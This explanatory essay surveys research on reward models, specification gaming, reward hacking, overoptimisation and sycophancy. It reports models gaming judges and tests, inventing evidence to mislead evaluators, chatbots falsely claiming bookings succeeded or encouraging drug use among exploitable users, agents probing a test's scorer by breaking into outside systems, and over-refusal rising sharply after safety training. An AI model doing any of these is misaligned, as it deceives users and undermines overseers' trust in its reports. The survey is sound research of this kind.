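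*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the size of a network can inflate the similarity scores used to support this claim. Wider networks, which use more numbers to represent each input, score higher on some measures by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a good match by luck is more likely. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to one network so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, and recalculated the best match many times. They then counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

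After this correction, the networks' overall arrangements of the inputs mostly stopped becoming more alike as the networks grew, but the networks still agreed on which inputs were closest to each other. If one network places a picture of a spaniel closest to pictures of other dogs, another network tends to do the same, even though the distances differ. With 1,001 inputs and ten nearest neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would share only 1% of neighbours by chance.

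The dispute continues. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the overall trend, so convergence on a larger scale remains possible. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models resemble one another more in how they process their inputs than in how they reason. On one common measure, untrained models were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design rather than learning. But Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates this measure, so the exact figures deserve caution.

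*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus about what the models are converging on. That question is important for safety because models trained on the same internet text could converge on what injures people, and also on people's mistaken beliefs about what is harmless.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained reward models on both families with the same human preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version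 to variations of "Freedom".

Across 54 versions of such questions, the Llama reward models favoured words about individual achievement more than the Gemma ones did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original models before any preference training. It reappeared when they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, and proved "surprisingly durable". In all 21 pairings of the underlying chat models, which varied in size, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with size.

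This result supports one step of Wentworth's argument, because what a model learned in pretraining clearly affected what it learned from human preferences. But it counts against the hope that larger models will converge on the same values by default. Both families presumably have concepts of love and freedom, so the difference may be in how much weight they give each. That could still matter for the climber, since two reward models trained on the same labels might differ on whether his freedom outweighs the risk to his life.

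## What happens when a learned standard is optimised

A reward model can match its raters' judgements on almost every ordinary answer and still be a poor guide once developers train a chatbot to score well on it. Training searches for whatever scores best, including answers that the reward model scores too high.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system, built with DeepMind, that learned simulated tasks from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. The same system produced the robot hand that Lang and Forré recall. The hand learned to get between the camera and the ball because the raters couldn't judge depth well from the video.

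The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they knew what the raters were missing. A developer who has never heard of a drug interaction can't add anything to the rater's screen that would reveal it.

### Specification gaming

The robot's behaviour is an example of specification gaming, since it earned the raters' approval without doing what they wanted. Specification gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a very small example, a simulated room of 25 squares with dirt on four of them. A robot could carry the dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the squares that didn't look dirty, so covered dirt passed as clean. A network trained on the sensor's count reached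 23 out of a possible 24 without taking any dirt to the bin.

Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and gave it demonstrations of proper cleaning. The retrained robot delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, and the sensor's count was again 23. Anyone who saw only the count would have thought the two robots equally good. The experiment used a single layout and a flaw Osei had added on purpose, so it illustrates how gaming works but can't show how often it happens. The penalty also required Osei to know the robot's tricks in advance.

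Specification gaming differs from a failure to generalise. Suppose the robot moves to a room with a different layout and keeps driving into a wall because it can't apply what it learned in training to the new conditions. The floor stays dirty and the sensor's count stays low, so the robot has failed by both the sensor's standard and its owner's. A developer can often tell the two problems apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the standard used in training, since a high score means the standard is at fault.

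Both problems can occur in the same pipeline. A reward model may fail to generalise to unusual answers and score some of them far too high, and the chatbot may then learn to write such answers.

A similar gap can appear after training, when people use a system. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, describe agents whose instructions leave out part of what the user wants. The easiest plan that satisfies the instructions as written may be one the user would never have accepted.

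### Why search finds the mistakes

The general problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Best-of-n sampling*, a simple way of choosing answers, shows why this can happen even to a very accurate measure. A chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose the reward model is right about 999 answers in 1,000, but the remaining one is harmful and scores higher than all the others. If the chatbot writes a single answer, the chance of a harmful one is 0.1%. If the reward model chooses from 100 answers, the chance that at least one is harmful, and that a harmful one is therefore chosen, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 answers it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. In every case, the reward model is still 99.9% accurate on a randomly chosen answer.

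This result depends on the direction of the mistakes. If the reward model had instead scored one good answer in 1,000 far too low, the search would have passed over it and picked another good one. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two reward models, although only one becomes dangerous when a system searches for high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an existing list of four kinds of Goodhart effect to explain what goes wrong. The mildest comes from random noise. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then

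expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as the true score, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score only 2 points above average. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why answers eventually get worse.

A decline is easier to explain if the proxy relies on a pattern that stops holding. Longer answers might always be better in the reward model's training data, for example. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the reward model keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to cause most of the decline they observed. Rewarding length can also fail among answers no longer than those in the training data. If informative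 answers tend to be longer, length will predict quality, but padding an answer won't make it more informative.

In the last kind, adversarial, the system being optimised manipulates the standard. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an AI-testing organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the test's answers.

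### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy *could* make behaviour worse. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how a system behaves, by the average total reward each one earns. A proxy reward is *hackable* with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, A and B, such that

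proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 to a robot that cleans the attic and 0 to a robot that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order to the owner, so the owner can leave one room, but not two, out of the instructions without making the proxy hackable.

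Small changes in the owner's values can matter too. Suppose the proxy counts all three rooms equally, but the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy then never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable. The attic and bedroom together score 2 on the proxy and are worth 2.5 to the owner, while the kitchen alone scores 1 but is worth 3.

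These proxies are safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, earns a proxy reward of only 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its work is worth less to the owner.

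Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on the current state and action. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if there are finitely many policies, and they don't all behave alike, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

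Chatbots choose words according to probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so they resemble the robots that act at random. If the theorem also applies to chatbots, practically every reward model that differs from the safety concept is hackable.

This conclusion doesn't imply much about harm, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the second policy is, or whether training would ever move from one to the other. A robot that fully optimises the attic-and-bedroom proxy still leaves at least two rooms clean. The definition also counts pairs that are no cause for concern because training is very unlikely to discover one of the policies. For example, the proxy for clean dishes would be hackable if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues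 say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and in 2022 they judged that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the requirement for an unhackable proxy far too strict. They want a definition to cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and to say how low the true reward must fall before hacking has occurred. Their proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the chatbot before RLHF. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition formally, the proxy is then hackable if

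true reward of the policy that maximises the proxy < true reward of the reference policy

Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, which is worth 1.5 to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom is worth 2, and one that cleans only the attic is worth 1, so only the second has hacked its proxy under this definition. Developers want to know whether optimisation would leave people worse off than before, and this definition comes closer to answering that. But the answer depends on the optimised system's true reward, which is the hardest thing to measure for safety.

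### Overoptimisation curves

Plotting how the true score changes during optimisation requires true scores for an enormous number of answers, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They called it the *gold* model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

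They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability ÷ old probability), the same quantity that RLHF penalises. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple approximation:

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the KL divergence is about 5.9 and d is about 2.4. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely follows

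R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The starting chatbot has an average score of 0. The a term is the improvement that each unit of distance would bring if the proxy stayed equally reliable, and the b term is the damage that builds up as it becomes less reliable.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, falls to 2.1 at d = 7, and returns to its starting value of 0 at d = 10. The proxy score rises throughout. The stage after the true score peaks is called *overoptimisation*. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, whereas the largest experiment used 60,000, for a d of about 3.2. Some of the curves measured in experiments turned down within that range.

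Gao and colleagues chose their formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of the run with 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a similar curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d), with its own coefficients. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further for the same improvement, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was more similar across the two.

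Proxy reward models held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. The chatbot's size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a more capable chatbot always exploits a reward model faster, because the study compared just two sizes.

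Penalising KL divergence, the standard protection in RLHF, didn't improve the best gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising. The researchers calculate that dividing the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they didn't test.

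For the question of safety, the experiment's largest limitation is that it treats the gold model, which supplies the proxy's labels, as always correct. It measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so if the gold model had given the ibuprofen answer a high score, a proxy that did the same would have been counted as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match their intent, and that their experiment leaves out this additional source of overoptimisation.

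### Later work on the curves

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons, which leaves the learned standard implicit in the chatbot. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs. They used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold score, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described their results well. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between distance and quality but didn't stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

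More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable true score depends on both the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence that the developer allows, K. Leaving out constants, the improvement grows as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The theory treats answers as having independent, normally distributed true scores. A system that has moved only a short way from its starting point can't have selected very strongly, so its gain is limited to about √K, where K measures how far it has moved. The gain is also limited to about √(log M), because a set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and carries no information about the rest. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons offer the search no more information, and moving further risks overoptimisation.

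To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold score reachable with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. These peak scores grew roughly as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, while M explained 57.1%. Because log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. According to the formula, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

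The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of the labels at random. This supports the view that random errors slow learning without changing what a system eventually learns. The experiment didn't include systematic errors like the one about vitamin B6, so the result offers no reassurance about them.

### How bad the decline could be

The worst outcome in the experiments was a chatbot that wrote poor answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, but argue that this won't last if systems become much more capable. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. A developer could use such an objective to reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the objective could also reward methods the developer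 never considered.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One has an untrained network, so it falls over and is useless but does no great harm. The other is extremely capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with terrible results for us. A real proxy lies between an arbitrary goal and the true one. They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective must contain an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences before a sufficiently capable system can safely maximise it. Less capable systems are safe, and a system with the right amount of capability produces valuable outcomes. This resembles the peak in the experimental curves, where some optimisation is better than either none or a great deal.

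The argument depends heavily on its conditions. The system has to find the policy that scores best on the proxy in the real world, which training a network on a reward only approximates. The theory also assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill leads to outcomes far worse than the present. That is plausible for a system powerful enough to reshape the world, but much less so for a chatbot that can only choose between answers about back pain. The paper therefore gives a reason to worry about extrapolating from today's mild failures, but it does not estimate when they would become severe.

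### Training against a safety judge

Most experiments on overoptimisation concern the general quality of answers, but *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) looked at safety. Its main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Developers can use such a judge for the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a stronger model. The dangerous mistakes are then harmful responses that the judge scores as very unlikely to be harmful, because the stronger model never examines them.

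Before any training, Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human labels. The judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Passing harmful responses is the error that matters under optimisation, because a chatbot optimised for the judge's approval can exploit only mistakes that lead to approval.

A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the same 30 responses. It missed 10.9% of harmful responses overall, so it would have missed about 3 of the 30 if its mistakes had been unrelated to Jev's. Much of the error is therefore systematic, and a vote among several judges would correct less of it than if their mistakes were independent.

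Lee and colleagues then trained two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the judge's probability that a response was not harmful as the reward on harmful requests. A different model labelled responses as harmful. In all 11 runs with this reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell, and in seven the fall was statistically significant. In nine of the 11, however, passed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because the harm that the judge could detect fell even faster under training.

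They also tried a yes-or-no reward from the same judge, which gave 1 to any response with less than a 50% probability of harm and 0 to the rest. The table compares one run of each kind on the same model, from the first 50 training steps to the last 150.

| Reward | Responses that were harmful | Harmful responses the judge confidently passed | Passed share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
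| Yes or no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |

The first two columns of figures are percentages of all responses to harmful requests. With the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose significantly in both runs. Yet on HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on both of these models fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have approved of the training.

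Part of the explanation may be that the model learns little from a yes-or-no reward. Training compared eight responses to each request, and if all eight received the same reward, the model learned nothing from that request. This happened for 92% of harmful requests when the reward was yes-or-no and for 70–75% when it was a probability. Runs that used yes-or-no verdicts from another judge didn't consistently show the same rise, so the form of the reward probably isn't the whole explanation.

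The errors that ran in one direction, the overlap between judges, and the two runs in which passed harm grew can be cited as evidence that models learn the proxy. But with the probability reward, penalising the harm that Jev recognised also reduced the harm it missed, which we would not expect if training always taught a model to exploit its judge's mistakes. The models may have learned something about harm that extends beyond the judge's verdicts, or they may simply have become more reluctant to answer. One of the models, trained on the probability alone, went from refusing 18% of a set of harmless but delicate requests to refusing 48% in one run and 77% in another.

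The result also depended on the choice of judge and reference model. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard, an openly available classifier, as the reward, passed harm did not change significantly according to one of their two reference models. According to the other, it rose in both runs, significantly in one. A developer who relied on only one reference model might have missed a sign of gaming or suspected it wrongly.

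Human labels didn't settle the matter. Two people labelled 200 responses from late in training. Among the 60 that Jev had confidently passed but the main reference model had flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". The reference model may therefore have greatly overestimated how much harm got through. But the two people agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa was 0.21) and never both considered a confidently passed response harmful. Ten confidently passed responses had a final label of "harmful", and the strongest models that the researchers tried as judges caught at most one of them. Some of these apparent shared mistakes may be borderline cases, like the climber's, in which it isn't clear that the judge was wrong.

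Each run also lasted only 300 steps. Passed harm could fall at first and then rise with further optimisation, just as the gold score rose and then fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. One run with a higher learning rate, which moves a model further at each step, still reduced passed harm from 1.91% to 0.77%. This is some evidence that the models weren't close to such a turning point, but a single run of the same length can't show where it would be.

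## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead

Lee and colleagues couldn't be sure which of their model's responses were harmful, partly because the people labelling them disagreed. Tasks with an answer key avoid this problem. If people approve of more answers after training, researchers can use the key to check whether the model gives more correct answers or has only become more convincing.

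Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading comprehension and programming tasks. For each reading question, the model chose between two answers about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

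The team trained the models with RLHF. For the reading task, it tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments like these, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the team instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

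Real people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
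|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before training. Readers judging outputs from the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

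The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more convincing than the original model's inventions. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained programming model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it.

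As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the answer key as the reward. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than it had before. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than chance. A similar method had almost perfectly caught a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

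### What the model and its judge could see

Wen and colleagues stressed that they had not designed their training to produce a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was realistic. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut the passages to a few hundred tokens.

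They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. For 86–88% of the examples, it judged that they didn't. Taking the middle figure, a perfect reader who answered the other 13% correctly and guessed on the rest would average

0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 50% = 56.5%

so even perfect reading could beat guessing by only 6.5 points. The reward model had even less to go on. It saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it, and the model had far more to gain from becoming persuasive than from becoming accurate.

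Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With the general type of reward, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but restored the shortened passages and the reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The reward hacking, as they define it, had disappeared while the information was still missing. This counts against their claim that the original hacking was due entirely to the missing information. The switch to a newer model or the added reasoning must have contributed. A model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays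 near chance may still be getting better at persuading people, which was the effect Wen and colleagues measured.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the repaired model's wrong answers would be. They also reran only one of the three settings. For programming, they inspected the code and found that it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the programs. The programming result is better supported than the reading results, provided that passing two easy tests is a fair substitute for human approval.

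When Chandna and colleagues raised these problems, the original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's inputs. They argued that people with little time can't check a long document, and that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never explains the choice. The paper's appendix does omit the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the chatbot's, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

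The reply is partly convincing, because real raters often can't see what they need to judge an answer. But it is a much weaker defence of withholding most of the passage from the model, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text. The dispute suggests that the gap between approval and correctness depends heavily on what the model and its judge can see. When both had the passage, training on approval also led to correct answers. That is encouraging for tasks where a developer can show the judge the evidence, but less so for cases like the ibuprofen answer.

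### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

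OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of 10%, flattery changes the total reward by

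0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13

so training discourages it. If their weight rises to 30%, the change is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.01, and training begins to encourage it, although nobody has altered the main signal or its opinion of flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the users had responded well. It was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback it had added to the training, so the check was likely to miss any fault that feedback had introduced.

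The episode is strong evidence that a model can please its users and still be worse by its developer's standard. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither post reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

### Users and paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in practice, but they distinguish this from the usual form of RLHF, which relies on paid annotators. Annotators follow instructions and usually have no personal stake in the conversation. A developer can tell them to put truth before friendliness and can drop careless ones. A user who presses thumbs-up has no guidelines and may be judging advice about her own marriage. She knows what she wanted from the conversation, and her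 feedback costs the developer nothing, but she usually gives it before she finds out whether the advice was good.

Data from Meta suggests that the difference matters in at least some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. Chatbot Arena records the votes of real users. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment records the choices of annotators in five countries. An automated grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

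| Dataset | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, Chatbot Arena users didn't favour agreement more than the workers who imitated users did. The large difference between the groups appears where someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. But the datasets also contain different conversations and answers from different models, so the identity of the raters may not explain all of the difference.

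Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that raters clearly preferred agreement when the user was right. For example, the gap was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. That preference is reasonable, but if users in the training data are mostly right, the labels fit "agree with true claims" and "agree with the user" almost equally well, and a model could learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

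*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot trains on ratings from users who are easy to exploit. Language models played the users, and the chatbot was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book travel, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

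In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rated it higher when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the rest proper advice. The majority's ratings didn't prevent this because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart from users' backgrounds.

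These chatbots often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Williams and colleagues had somewhat more success using another model to filter out bad conversations, but this sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

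The simulated users were designed to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit a small group without anyone intending it, and that a developer who looks only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

### What raters and reward models overvalue

Paid annotators also have measurable biases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group mark errors in answers and another group rate the same answers for overall quality. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Harmful answers were too rare in the sample to estimate how heavily people penalise them.

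Hosking and colleagues also instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Ordinary annotators missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded authoritative. More assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although assertiveness may not explain all of the correlation. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive, because the models differed in many other ways.

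A reward model can pick up such biases from its raters and add others of its own. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, describe a way to search for them before anyone trains a chatbot against the reward model. A language model looks at some answers and their scores and suggests features that the reward model might like. Other models then rewrite answers so that each pair differs, as far as possible, only in one feature. The feature counts as a bias if

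average reward with the feature − average reward without it > 0

and a strong language model, acting as the judge, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The method keeps the most promising features, asks for variations on them and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models. In a final test on new prompts, they confirmed 10 of 17 candidate biases. One strange discovery was a preference for answers with three spaces between words. A typing error in a sample answer had led the search to test spelling mistakes, which the reward model scored lower, and then extra spaces, which it scored higher.

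A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding specific, plausible but false details to an answer raised its average reward by 2.52. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference predicts that a rater would choose the fabricated version about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

Extra spaces are unlikely to appeal to many raters, so the reward model probably acquired that bias when it generalised from their choices. But raters might well have rewarded the false details, because invented evidence also convinced readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether a bias came from the raters or from the reward model's generalisation. Their judge is also a language model rather than a person, so they would miss any bias it shares with the reward model.

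### Does sycophancy come from preference training?

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. A model that flatters people after preference training might have done so before it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked for this in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

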